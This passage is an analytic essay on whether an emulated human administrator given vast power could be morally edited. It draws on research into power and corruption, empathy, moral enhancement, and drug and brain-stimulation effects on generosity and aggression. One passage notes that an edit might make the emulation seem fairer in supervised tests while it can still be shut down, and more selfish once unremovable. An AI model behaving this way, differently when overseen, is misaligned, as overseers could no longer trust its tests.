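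A much larger study did not reproduce this result. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people at 20 universities and online, and found an effect of 0.03. The data were compatible with anything from a tiny effect in the opposite direction to one of about 0.10. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead task in person and adapted it for American and British participants online. Only the online American sample leaned in the predicted direction, and the combined result showed no clear effect.

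Galinsky and others have defended the method of having people recall an experience of power. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) argue that its effect depends on how easily the memory comes to mind, which might explain some failed replications. Ebersole and colleagues found that people who wrote longer essays did not show a larger effect, although length is only a rough sign of ease. Even if Lammers and colleagues are right, an effect that depends on ease of recall is weak grounds for altering a brain.

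In *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (2014), Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi looked for effects of power on the brain. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, they randomly assigned people to write about having power, being under someone's power or an ordinary day, then showed them a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball. Watching a movement slightly prepares the viewer's own muscles to make it, an effect called motor resonance. The researchers measured this by sending magnetic pulses into the part of the brain that controls the hand and recording how strongly a hand muscle twitched. People who had written about having power showed less resonance than those who had written about lacking it.

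The experiment involved only a few dozen people and used the same kind of essay that had no effect in *Many Labs 3*. It also measured twitches in a hand muscle, which are very different from concern for other people. The administrator could have strong motor resonance and still cut a hospital's budget without asking the nurses.

### Self-interest and bribes

DeCelles and colleagues' *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) provides the most direct evidence that power reveals character. They measured moral identity, which is how central being moral is to a person's self-image. In a survey of 173 working adults, those who felt powerful at work were more likely to cut corners if their moral identity was weak, and less likely if it was strong. In an experiment, 102 students took points from a shared pool that would pay nobody if they emptied it. Students who had first written about an ordinary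 day took roughly 6.5 points each, whatever their moral identity. Among students who had written about having power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5.

If power works this way, it could make some people kinder and others less kind with no average effect, which would fit what Zhu and colleagues found. The assembly should then choose somebody with a strong moral identity, and an edit that strengthened that identity beforehand might help. But the experiment was small, and the students only recalled having power.

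In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could choose a payout that increased their own earnings but reduced the group's total. The researchers varied the number of followers and the range of payouts available. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders made more corrupt decisions when they had more followers, and also when they had more choices.

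The second study followed leaders among its 240 participants over repeated decisions. Corruption was highest among leaders with both more power and more natural testosterone. Participants who had scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish decisions at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. This is the worst result for the laboratory's plan because, if the administrator's fairness resembles honesty in this experiment, the benefit of increasing it would wear off after her first months in office. The testosterone result also raises a problem specific to emulations. Engineers who model the administrator's hormones must choose their levels, so they could make her more or less corruptible without intending an edit.

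Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, used a similar design in which leaders had one follower or three, and three or four ways of dividing the money. Leaders with more followers used less principled moral reasoning. This supports the idea that power changes people, although the study did not exactly repeat the earlier experiment. Bendahan and DeCelles disagree about whether good character protects a leader. The money game deserves more weight because its participants held power, but honesty and moral identity are different traits, and one might protect a leader even if the other does not.

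*Neural basis of corruption in power-holders* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports brain scans of 39 students in China as they decided whether to accept bribes. Each student saw how another person had reported the outcome of a game. Sometimes the person had lied to earn more and offered the student a share for letting the lie pass. In half the trials, the lie also took money from a third party. Students accepted about 83 percent of offers from people who had told the truth, 67 percent of bribes that hurt nobody in particular and 62 percent of bribes that hurt the third party.

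The researchers fitted several formulas to these choices. In slightly simplified notation, the best one gives the value V of an option as

V = aB + (b − θq)M + ωqT + c|B − M|

where M is the money for the student, B the money for the person making the offer, and T the money for the third party, if there is one. The number q is 1 for a bribe and 0 for an honest offer. The other letters are weights that differ from person to person. The weight θ measures reluctance to take dirty money, and ω measures concern for the third party. The larger the value of accepting compared with refusing, the likelier the student was to accept. On average b was 16.0 and θ was 5.9, so a yuan from a bribe counted for about 63 percent of an honest one.

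Activity in the anterior insula, a region involved in unpleasant feelings, varied with the ill-gotten gain, while activity where the temporal and parietal lobes meet varied with the third party's loss. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in the upper side of the front of the brain, was more active when students refused bribes that would have hurt someone.

Hu and colleagues calculated θ and ω from choices, and no single place in the brain contains these numbers, so an editor could not find them and fix them in place. Every student in the experiment held power, so it shows how people with power weigh a bribe, but not what power does to them. The bribers were fictitious, and the researchers never asked whether the students had believed they were real. Abdullah, Mat Saat and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroanatomy and Neurophysiology of the Corrupt-Prone Brain*, conclude that current evidence does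 not support using brain scans to diagnose or predict corruption in individuals. The assembly should therefore distrust any laboratory that offers to certify the administrator from a pattern of activity in her emulated insula.

### Hubris syndrome

The best-known claim that long periods in power change people comes from David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had worked in neurology, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson. In *Hubris Syndrome* (2009), they described a disorder that leaders acquire in office. They said it usually follows great success and years with few constraints, and tends to fade when leaders lose power. They listed 14 signs and required at least three for a diagnosis, including one from a group of five they considered distinctive, such as identifying with the nation or expecting history or God to vindicate one's decisions. Most of the other signs also appear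 among those of narcissistic personality disorder.

Owen and Davidson reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and judged that David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had developed hubris syndrome. If they are right, success alone can make an ordinary ambitious politician reckless and contemptuous, and choosing a better candidate would not be enough to prevent it.

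However, they diagnosed these leaders from a distance, by reading about their careers, when they already knew how those careers had turned out. Stubbornness that would look like courage after a victory may look like illness after a failed war. Owen was also a politician judging other politicians, some of whom he had opposed. American psychiatrists became careful about such judgments after 1964, when the magazine *Fact* reported that 1,189 of them considered the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater psychologically unfit for office. Goldwater sued the magazine and won. Since 1973 the American Psychiatric Association has told its members not to offer professional opinions on public figures they have not examined.

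Peter Garrard, Owen and colleagues looked for more objective signs in *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (2014) by comparing the speech of Thatcher and Blair with that of John Major, a prime minister who did not meet the criteria. Some features changed over time. Blair, for example, used "I", "me" and "sure" more the longer he was in office. But throughout their time in office, Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major did. Because that difference was there from the start, it looks more like something they brought with them than an effect of power, though three prime ministers are too few to settle the question.

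### What an editor would have to hold steady

The research points to four ways in which power might make the administrator more dangerous. One, discussed less here than the others, is a sense of entitlement. In *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2013) cite a 1972 experiment by David Kipnis and say that power usually produces this sense, though they add that the consequences of power are not always bad. Kipnis had students manage workers who did not exist. Managers who could raise pay or dismiss people thought less of the workers' performance, and wanted less social contact with them, than managers without those powers.

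| Possible mechanism | How well the evidence supports it | What an editor would have to hold steady |
|---|---|---|
| Greater sensitivity to rewards | Fairly well. Sabey and colleagues found stronger links with approach than with inhibition, but the effects are modest and many of the data are correlational. | How strongly praise and success attract her compared with how strongly warnings deter her, without making her indifferent to success |
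| Lowered inhibition | Moderately. Wei and Jiao found a weak negative correlation (−0.14) between power and inhibited behaviour, but holding a high position without feeling powerful had the opposite effect. | Her readiness to stop and reconsider, especially when angry, without making her reluctant to speak or act |
| Reduced attention to others | Poorly. The perspective-taking effect failed in Ebersole and colleagues' large replication, and the study of motor resonance was small. | Her habit of asking what other people know, want and fear |
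| Sense of entitlement | Weakly. The evidence comes mostly from old experiments and from judgements about famous leaders. | Her beliefs about what others owe her and whether rules apply to her |

The laboratory's offer to weaken her temper mainly addresses inhibition, since a milder temper would leave her less to restrain. Making her fairer might counter a sense of entitlement, if that included fairness about her own share. Neither change would keep her from becoming more attracted to success or more confident of achieving it, which are the best-supported effects of power.

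Holding a trait steady is also hard. To learn the job, the administrator needs to become more confident when she succeeds and more cautious when she fails. An editor would have to prevent the changes that come from flattery and impunity while permitting those that come from experience, even though both would alter the same connections in her brain. If the laboratory froze her level of caution, it might be too low for an epidemic and too high for a routine budget.

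Her surroundings matter too. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* describes a model in which powerful people act on whatever response is most prominent at the moment, which comes from the situation when its signals are strong and from their own dispositions otherwise. If that is right, the assembly could prevent some bad conduct by making other people's needs hard to ignore, for example by requiring her to hear from patients before she closed a hospital. Keltner et al. (2008) argue that groups also restrain powerful members through reputation and gossip. Both depend on people noticing what a leader has done and talking about it before she acts again, which ordinary citizens could not do with an emulation that experienced years between news bulletins.

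### Minutes and decades

Much of the experimental evidence concerns power that lasted for minutes. People wrote a short essay about having power, or divided money among strangers. The students in the bribery experiment made all their decisions in about half an hour and took home at most 166 yuan, roughly 22 euros. Nobody can assign people at random to govern a country for ten years, so researchers have to guess how these small effects develop. They might fade as leaders get used to their position, or grow because a leader who dismisses one critic will hear less criticism the next time.

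Studies of real leaders cover longer periods but cannot isolate the effect of power. A minister who has spent twenty years in office has also aged, has probably slept badly, and has outlasted rivals who may have been more scrupulous. The administrator's emulation would not need to age or lose sleep, so even a reliable finding about veteran politicians might not apply to her.

Her thirty years in charge of hospitals and finances are better evidence about her than any of these experiments. She held real power throughout and showed no worse fault than a short temper. But ministers and auditors oversaw her, her colleagues could answer back at the same speed, and the assembly is proposing to give her much more power than she had then. At full speed, the emulation would live through 72 years, the length of Louis XIV's reign in France, in less than four weeks.

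## Which traits to change, and by how much

The laboratory has offered to weaken the administrator's temper and strengthen her sense of fairness. "Temper" and "sense of fairness" each cover several tendencies, and changing some of them would make her a worse ruler, so an engineer could not act on the offer as worded. "Empathy", which the offer omits but many people would want most in a ruler, has the same problem.

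### Empathy

Zaki (2016), in *Empathy*, treats sharing feelings, understanding them and being motivated to help as three components of empathy. If a man whose daughter died in one of the region's hospitals comes to see the administrator, she might feel some of his grief, work out that he blames the night staff, or want things to go better for him. The motivation to help is close to what other writers call concern, a desire that other people fare well for their own sake.

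Understanding feelings is a skill, and its value depends on how a person uses it. In *Against Empathy*, a talk about his book of the same name, Bloom (2016) calls it a form of intelligence that con men and torturers also need. More of it would make the administrator better at calming ministers, but also at frightening them.

The argument for making emulated minds feel more of what others feel is that such feelings move people to act. Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, describes experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Batson led people to empathize with a peer, and they then accepted electric shocks in that person's place. Prinz suspects that guilt and the prospect of feeling good explain part of the result, but he does not dismiss it.

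Another of Batson's experiments resembles the administrator's old job. As Bloom tells it, people read about Sheri Summers, a dying eight-year-old who was low on the waiting list for a treatment that would ease her pain. Most left her where she was, because other children had waited longer or needed it more. People who had first imagined her feelings tended to move her up, which pushed another child down. Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on whoever is near, attractive or familiar, and is insensitive to how many people are affected. Empathy can also increase aggression. Bloom and his colleagues told people about an invented atrocity against journalists in Egypt or Kenya and asked how the American government should respond. The more empathy people had, the more willing they were to strike back, which a ruler with an army could do.

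Bloom and Prinz both prefer concern for others to sharing their feelings. In Prinz's example, a drug addict has just taken another dose. Someone who shared her feelings would be elated, while someone concerned about her would worry. Prinz also wants people to rely on emotions such as anger and guilt, which they can feel about a kind of act, such as torture, even if they can't picture the victims.

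*Empathy and Its Discontents* (Bloom, 2017) argues that compassion motivates moral action better than empathy, the sharing of others' feelings. In a commentary on the article, Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017) reply that much of the research Bloom cites, including work on why people give more to one named child than to many, measured compassion rather than empathy. This is a serious problem for Bloom's position, because an editor who raised an emulation's compassion instead of its empathy might get the same favouritism. They add that cold calculation has biases too, since people may prefer saving 20 lives out of 25 to saving 22 out of 300.

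Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, would keep empathy but guide it with reason. People can choose to imagine what a stranger feels, and they can use reason to identify whom they have overlooked. Zaki, in *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, argues that people often fail to empathize because they do not want to, particularly when they would lose something by it. He concedes that principles are a better guide to policy than empathy.

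The administrator would have time for deliberate imagining. Spending one minute on each of three million people, without a break, would take nearly six years of her time but only about two days of the region's. It might exhaust her, though. Persson and Savulescu accept that too much empathy can overwhelm people and stop them from helping. And if Zaki is right, a greater capacity for empathy would do little good in a ruler who avoided thinking about the patients she was about to disappoint.

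Concern is therefore a better target than shared feeling for a ruler, provided that she also checks whom her concern leaves out. But a ruler who cared intensely about people's welfare, and little about their wishes, might run their lives for them. The addict in Prinz's example, for instance, may not want anybody's help.

### Impulse control

Impulse control is the ability to hold back an urge long enough to judge whether to act on it. Bloom told an audience that if he wanted to know which of them might rob him, he would ask about past violence and self-control rather than test their empathy. He says studies have found no connection between low empathy and aggression. Persson and Savulescu reply that psychopaths also fail to imagine their own futures, which helps explain why fear of punishment does not restrain them. Either way, better self-control should help someone whose known fault is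 losing her temper.

More self-control would help an emulated mind pursue any goal, though, including a bad one. A patient ruler who wants to get rid of independent judges can wait for each to retire, replace them with friends one at a time and never reveal his aim in public, while an impatient one gives himself away. In Douglas's example, Heinrich Himmler believed that morality required him to exterminate the Jews and therefore to suppress his sympathy for them. More self-control would only have made him better at suppressing that sympathy.

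Weakening the administrator's temper also differs from strengthening her control over it. With a weaker temper, she would feel less anger, including at a builder who had forged a fire-safety certificate. With stronger control, she would still feel the anger but have time to decide what to do about it. Stronger control seems better up to a point, since a ruler who examined every impulse might never act on a good one. In *Virtue Engineering*, a talk on using brain technology to improve conduct, Hughes (2007) suggests that the ideal lies somewhere between conscientiousness and spontaneity.

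At full speed, the administrator could sleep on an insult for eight hours of her own time and still answer it within half a minute of outside time. The assembly might get much of the benefit of editing her to be more restrained just by holding her angry orders for that half minute before anyone received them. However, she could spend the delay dwelling on the insult.

### Fairness

A sense of fairness, as Persson and Savulescu describe it, includes judging what is fair and wanting to correct unfairness. It could lead the administrator to help people who are badly off through bad luck, even if she found them unappealing, and to apply to herself the rules she makes for others.

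But Persson and Savulescu connect this sense with tit-for-tat, the strategy of repaying harm with harm and benefit with benefit. If the edit strengthened that strategy, the administrator might punish a surgeon for an unavoidable death or find good jobs for the politicians who had supported her appointment, and sincerely believe that both were fair.

Weakening the administrator's anger and strengthening her sense of fairness might therefore work against each other. In an earlier definition, Persson and Savulescu count proper anger, along with proper gratitude and forgiveness, as part of being just. A laboratory that weakened her anger might also weaken her motive to act against fraud. If it strengthened her sense of fairness as well, she would find more to be angry about.

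People also disagree about what is fair. If the region can afford one new clinic, some will want it where people are sickest, some where taxpayers have waited longest, and others will want the money divided equally between districts. Persson and Savulescu admit that philosophers still argue over whether justice means getting what one deserves or a more equal distribution. They note that people once seem to have thought it just for disabled people to be worse off. Simply making the administrator care more about fairness would make her pursue her existing view of it with more determination, whether or not that view was right.

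### Weakening only the worst motives

Douglas proposes weakening only "counter-moral emotions", such as strong racial aversion and the impulse to violent aggression. His proposal avoids much of this dispute, because philosophers who base morality on reason and those who base it on sympathy should both want less of these emotions. But the two emotions need different limits in a ruler. In his reply to Harris, Douglas doubts that hatred of foreigners is normally useful to morality, so an editor could aim to remove it completely. He thinks aggression can be right in a just war, however, and someone who commands soldiers and police may need to be capable of it.

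Even a perfect edit of this kind would not be enough for someone in power. A ruler with no racial aversion or violent impulses could still close the only clinic in a valley because the savings excite her and she never thinks about the people who live there. No counter-moral emotion would have caused that decision. A private citizen can often avoid doing wrong by leaving other people alone, but a ruler has to look after people, which takes good motives as well as the absence of bad ones. The proposal also does not cover the best-supported effect of power, a growing attraction to success, because few moral views condemn that attraction in itself. It might not even cover the administrator's temper, since nobody has accused her of violence.

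### Why more is not always better

More sympathy would improve a cold person, but Douglas thinks it is unlikely to improve someone already overwhelmed by sympathy. Good motives can also tempt other people to behave badly. He imagines two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who agree to limit their catches so fish stocks can recover. Each can see the other's motives but not his catch, and Jim cares only about his own payoff.

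Jim, a selfish fisherman, has an agreement with Jack. If Jim sees that Jack will cheat, he gets 5 by keeping the agreement and 1 by breaking it, so he keeps it. If he sees that Jack will always keep his word, he gets 10 by keeping the agreement and 11 by breaking it, so Jack's honesty leads him to cheat. Slightly different payoffs reverse the result. Sam, another selfish fisherman, gets 10 by keeping his agreement with an honest partner and only 9 by breaking it, so her honesty leads him to keep it. Douglas concludes that better motives probably would not increase free-riding overall.

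That conclusion is less reassuring for the administrator, because Jim can exploit Jack only by knowing his motives, and an assembly that edited its ruler would presumably have to tell the public what it had changed. Anyone negotiating with her could look for bargains like Jim's. If a neighbouring region knew she couldn't bear to cut off its water, it might stop paying the bill. She needs enough concern to dislike cutting off the water, and enough of the tit-for-tat instinct to do it or at least make the threat believable.

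### Direct and indirect enhancement

Schaefer (2014), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, distinguishes direct moral enhancement, which is meant to bring someone's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks is right, from indirect enhancement. The indirect kind is meant to make people more reliable at working out what is right and doing it, without the enhancer having to decide what that is. Schaefer favours better reasoning and less akrasia (acting against one's own judgement). He suggests that making people better philosophers may be one of the best ways to make them morally better.

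His objection to the direct kind is that the enhancer may be wrong. Douglas recalls that people later used brain stimulation to try to "cure" homosexuality, many of them no doubt believing they were doing good. The danger is greater with a ruler than with an ordinary citizen, because a ruler can make an implanted doctrine law. If the region also used her edited state as the starting point for its ten thousand officials, the government would lose many of the people who might have argued with her.

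Indirect enhancement has the opposite weakness, because it may leave bad aims unchanged. Schaefer claims only that better reasoning tends to lead to better moral results. Molhoek (2021) discusses a study in which more intelligent people reported more helpful and cooperative behaviour, but points out that war and genocide also take cooperation. He would therefore raise intelligence and empathy together. Openness to argument is not always a benefit either. Hughes describes an experiment in which people who had drunk caffeine changed their minds more often after hearing arguments against their views. He thinks the caffeine helped them pay attention, while journalists reported that caffeine makes people suggestible. A ruler with the same openness might learn more from her critics but also give in more often to lobbyists.

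The laboratory's offer includes both direct and indirect enhancement. If the administrator believes that her outbursts are wrong, helping her control them is indirect, because it lets her act on her own judgement. If she thinks that her ministers deserve to be shouted at, the same edit is direct, because it imposes somebody else's opinion on her. Strengthening her sense of fairness is direct if the laboratory has a particular idea of fairness in mind, and someone would have to choose that idea. Weakening a racial aversion is also direct, but Schaefer's worry has much less force there because so few defensible moral views would object.

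The assembly should therefore prefer indirect changes and allow direct ones only where moral agreement is very wide. That policy suits the administrator because her thirty years in office give some evidence that her aims are decent. It would not suit a candidate with cruel aims, and the assembly would do better to reject that person than to trust a laboratory to replace those aims.

### A specification for the editor

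Even if the laboratory can change all these traits, it has no unit for measuring concern or fairness, so an upper limit on the edit has to describe what the administrator should still do or refuse to do afterward. Batson's waiting-list experiment gives one such limit. The edit has gone too far if the administrator would now move Sheri Summers ahead of children in greater need.

| Trait | Direction | Upper limit | What must not move |
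|---|---|---|---|
| Control over anger | Raise | She can still act at once in an emergency. | Her capacity for anger at serious wrongdoing, and her readiness to disagree openly |
| Sharing feelings | Leave alone | Its present level | Her ability to notice distress |
| Understanding feelings | Leave alone | Its present level | Her honesty with the people she understands |
| Concern for others | Raise slightly, and only if her record shows neglect | She leaves Sheri Summers in her place and still enforces agreements. | Her respect for what people want for themselves |
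| Fairness | Raise only her willingness to apply her own standards to herself | She punishes others no more harshly than before and does not punish accidents. | Her willingness to hear arguments about what is fair |
| Aversion to particular groups | Weaken, if tests find any | Complete removal | Her memories, and her true beliefs about those groups |

If giving an emulated person more control over her anger also made her indifferent to a forged safety certificate, the laboratory would have to make a smaller change or leave her temper unchanged.

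## Whether drugs and brain stimulation can shift moral traits

An editor could follow such a specification only if altering a brain can change concern, fairness or anger. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave healthy volunteers a drug or stimulated their brains through the scalp, then observed how they shared money, punished cheats or judged hypothetical killings.

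### A weight on other people's money

*Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (Hu, Moisa and Ruff, 2026) describes an attempt to make people more generous by synchronizing two parts of the brain. The researchers' laboratory had earlier recorded people's brain activity while they shared money, and found that they tended to share more when a frontal region and a parietal region, further back, were strongly synchronized in the gamma band, a range of fast electrical rhythms. To find out whether the synchrony caused the generosity, the researchers passed weak alternating currents through the scalps of 44 students in Zurich, so that both regions received the same rhythm of 72 cycles per second at the same time. For comparison, they used a slower rhythm of 12 cycles per second and a sham treatment, in which the current came on for only two seconds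 in every 27. The students did not know which treatment they were getting.

Each student made 540 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. The researchers analysed the roughly 312 choices in which helping the partner cost the student money. Students chose the generous option 16 percent of the time under the fast rhythm, 15 percent under sham and 14 percent under the slow rhythm.

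To find out what had changed, the researchers fitted a formula to the choices. The value U of an option is

U = (1 − ω)S + ωO

where S is the student's own money, O is the partner's money and ω is the weight the student puts on the partner. A student with ω = 0 ignores the partner, and one with ω = 0.5 counts both people equally. If D is the value of the generous option minus the value of the selfish one, the probability of choosing generously is

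P = 1 / (1 + e^(−λD))

where λ measures how consistently the student picks the option with the higher value. The average ω was 0.13 under sham and 0.15 under the fast rhythm.

Stimulation of this strength matters only when a decision is already close. Suppose the generous option costs a student 2 tokens and gives the partner 13 more. Before stimulation, with ω = 0.13, D is −2 × 0.87 + 13 × 0.13, or −0.05, so the student slightly prefers to be selfish. After stimulation, with ω = 0.15, D is −2 × 0.85 + 13 × 0.15, or +0.25. If λ were 1, the chance of a generous choice would rise from 49 to 56 percent. But if generosity cost 10 tokens and gave the partner 19, D would be about −6.2 before and −5.7 after, and the student would almost certainly refuse both times.

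The formula also helps to rule out the possibility that the current simply made students' choices more erratic, which would also lead students who usually choose selfishly to make more generous choices. A version of the model in which λ changed with the type of stimulation fitted the data less well, which suggests that the students did care slightly more about the partner's money.

The evidence for this small effect is weak. Hu and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the comparison with sham stimulation just included zero. They did not record brain activity during the stimulation, so they could not confirm that it had synchronized the two regions. The effect was also clear only when students were getting less than their partners, and even then generous choices rose only from 10 to 12 percent. Students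 who were getting more chose generously 20 percent of the time with or without the current. The difference between the two situations was not statistically significant, but it is discouraging for the administrator's case, because a ruler is usually better off than the people whose money she is dividing.

### When nobody can punish

An older experiment produced larger effects and a more worrying pattern. In *Changing social norm compliance with noninvasive brain stimulation*, Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013) applied a weak direct current over the right lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the side of the front of the brain. Researchers generally expect a positive electrode to make the tissue under it more active and a negative one to make it less active. Scientific American's *Brain Stimulation Can Control Compliance with Social Norms* gives the main figures. Without stimulation, people shared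 10 to 25 percent of their winnings with a partner who could not punish them, and 40 to 50 percent with one who could. When punishment was possible, the positive electrode raised the amount they gave by 33.5 percent and the negative electrode lowered it by 22.7 percent.

When punishment was impossible, the effects reversed, and the positive electrode made people give less. Neither electrode changed what people thought was fair or how much punishment they expected. Ruff told Scientific American that the stimulation makes people's behaviour depend more on whether somebody can punish them, but does not make them "better people".

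An emulation with unchecked power would be like the player whom nobody can punish. Suppose the laboratory made an edit that worked like the positive electrode and tested it while the assembly could still shut down the administrator's emulation. She would seem fairer than before, but the same edit might make her more selfish once she was in office and nobody could remove her. An edit with the opposite effect might make her more generous in office, but she would look worse in every supervised test. The first edit would be useful only if courts and auditors could still punish her.

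The neuroscientist Joshua Buckholtz, who did not take part in the study, suggested in Live Science's *Zapping the Brain Makes People Obey Social Norms* that the threat of punishment might change how the region connects with other parts of the brain. If so, an engineer could not predict an edit's effect by studying only the edited region.

Another experiment on the same region gave a conflicting result. Darby and Pascual-Leone (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, describe a study in which Strang and colleagues used slow magnetic pulses, which researchers usually expect to dampen activity. People then gave less whether or not their partner could retaliate, but Ruff's result suggests that dampening should make them give more when the partner could not. Strang's participants played after the stimulation, while Ruff's played during it. Still, the assembly could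 not rely on either study, because they disagree about how people act when no one can retaliate, which is the case that matters most for an unaccountable ruler.

Gross, Emmerling and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulation of Pro-Sociality and Rule-Following with Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, tested whether the region restrains selfishness or does something more general. Their 103 participants dragged balls into a blue or an orange box, and each choice gained or lost a few cents for themselves or for another person. They chose freely in one part and were given an arbitrary rule in the other, such as always to use the blue box, even when this cost somebody money.

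About a third of the participants obeyed the rule every time. The others nearly always obeyed when it paid, but when obeying was costly, they obeyed 52 percent of the time under the negative electrode and 32 percent under the positive one. The pattern was the same when the cost fell on another person. People under the negative electrode were also more selfish when they chose freely, but a rule requiring them to share more made them less selfish. Gross and colleagues concluded that the region helps people weigh rules against their own goals. The result is tentative because neither group differed significantly from the sham group.

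If they are right, dampening this region would make the administrator more obedient to rules, including harmful ones, and exciting it would make her follow her own aims more closely. Obedience would offer less protection once she became ruler, because she would then write many of the rules that other people wrote in her old job.

### Calming an angry ruler

Several teams have tried to reduce aggression by stimulating the front of the brain. In one study that Darby and Pascual-Leone list, a current meant to excite the right side made people retaliate less after being left out of a computer ball game. In another, the same kind of current reduced unprovoked aggression, but only in men. A third study, by the same lead researcher, found no effect. Exciting the left side while dampening the right made people more aggressive towards somebody who had criticized them, which fits the idea that the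 right side restrains anger. But in one experiment, magnetic pulses meant to dampen the right side also reduced aggression.

Less aggression can also mean less willingness to punish. In a simulated jury task, people gave criminals lighter punishments after magnetic pulses to either side of the prefrontal cortex, although they blamed the criminals just as much. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Dampening the right prefrontal cortex made people accept more offers that they still considered unfair. After a similar edit, an emulated administrator might recognize a fraud and still not punish it.

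Drugs that calm people do not all have the same moral effects. Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, gave 41 volunteers a small dose of the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam on one day and a placebo on another. The volunteers read dilemmas in which they could save several people by directly harming one, for example by pushing a stranger to his death. They accepted the harm in 34 percent of cases on the placebo and 40 percent on lorazepam. Martinez and colleagues note that in earlier research, propranolol, a heart drug that also reduces emotional arousal, made people less willing to cause such harm.

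These cases were imaginary, and refusing to sacrifice one person may not always be right. Still, an edit that calmed the administrator by reducing her anxiety rather than her anger might stop her shouting at ministers and also make her less reluctant to approve a dangerous treatment.

### Serotonin and the price of pain

*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) reports the largest effect of any drug discussed here. The researchers gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of the chemical messenger serotonin. Each volunteer then made 172 choices that traded money for mildly painful electric shocks. The money always went to the volunteer, but the shocks went to either the volunteer or a stranger. At the end, the researchers carried out one choice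 picked at random.

On the placebo, people would give up an average of 44 pence to spare the stranger one shock and 35 pence to spare themselves one. On citalopram, they would give up 73 pence and 60 pence. Over the whole experiment, people on the drug chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves. The effect was stronger in people who received more of the drug for their body weight, so chance is a less likely explanation. The drug did not change how much current people could bear, so it seems to have changed how bad they thought the shocks were rather than how much the shocks hurt.

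Citalopram raised both prices by about two thirds, so it did not make people care more about the stranger relative to themselves. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a hypothesis that would explain this, in which serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something unpleasant. Such restraint would often be useful in a powerful person. But a ruler also has to do unpleasant things, such as closing a contaminated ward or ordering a quarantine, and one who shrank from causing any harm might wait too long.

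Serotonin may also affect the administrator's temper. According to *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, people turned down more offers in the ultimatum game after researchers lowered their serotonin, giving up money to deny it to the other player. Raising serotonin might therefore make her less vindictive, although the effect of lowering it does not prove this.

In a second experiment, Crockett and colleagues gave 86 other people a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine levels. People on the placebo would pay more to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. On levodopa this difference largely disappeared, and people gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment than those on the placebo did. The effect was weaker than citalopram's, but it suggests that engineers who increased dopamine signalling to make an emulation more energetic might accidentally make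 it less considerate.

### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and breastfeeding, once looked like the most promising moral drug. In 2005 Kosfeld and colleagues reported that a nasal spray of it made people more trusting. In their experiment, players who had taken oxytocin were more willing to send money to a stranger, who would receive triple the amount and decide how much to send back. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022) report in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* that the 2005 paper became the most cited on the hormone.

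Leng and colleagues cite a 2015 review that counted six failed attempts to repeat the result. The original paper's senior author then joined a large replication whose team registered its plan in advance, so that nobody could adjust the analysis to suit the data. In 2020 that team concluded that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". It is also uncertain how much of the spray reaches the brain. The doses raise oxytocin in the blood far above normal levels, so any effects might begin elsewhere in the body.

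A Belgian team got an even more striking result and then failed to repeat it. In their original study, 60 men answered questions about their sex lives and put the answers in an envelope, which they could leave open, seal, or seal and tape. Men who had taken oxytocin were far more likely to leave it open, an enormous effect (d = 2.29). *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) describes two further attempts, with 95 and 61 men, which found no clear effect (−0.10 and −0.15), although one of them used questions about the experimenters instead. In the original study, the experimenter knew who had taken the hormone, and Lane and colleagues suspect that he may have influenced the men without realizing it. An assembly that saw dramatic results from an edit should likewise ask whether the people testing the emulation knew it had been edited.

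Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an oxytocin trial with better safeguards, reported in *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*. They registered the trial and randomly assigned 180 young adults to oxytocin, the related hormone vasopressin or a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received which. The researchers analysed results from 162 people. Those on oxytocin reported more guilt and shame than those on the placebo when they imagined harming somebody deliberately, with effects of about half a standard deviation. They reported no more guilt about accidents. They were also less willing to endorse directly harming one person to save others.

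Each group had only about 50 people, and nobody has shown that imagined guilt stops people from doing harm. The finding would still interest an editor, because guilt about deliberate harm is more specific than general kindness. Such guilt might restrain a ruler who wanted to ruin a critic, but it would do little about harm she caused without noticing.

Oxytocin might also make people partial. Zheng and colleagues note that earlier research had linked it both to altruism towards everybody and to parochial altruism, which is generosity towards one's own group. If the link to parochial altruism is real, a ruler with a stronger response to oxytocin might favour the hospitals where she used to work over a valley she had never visited.

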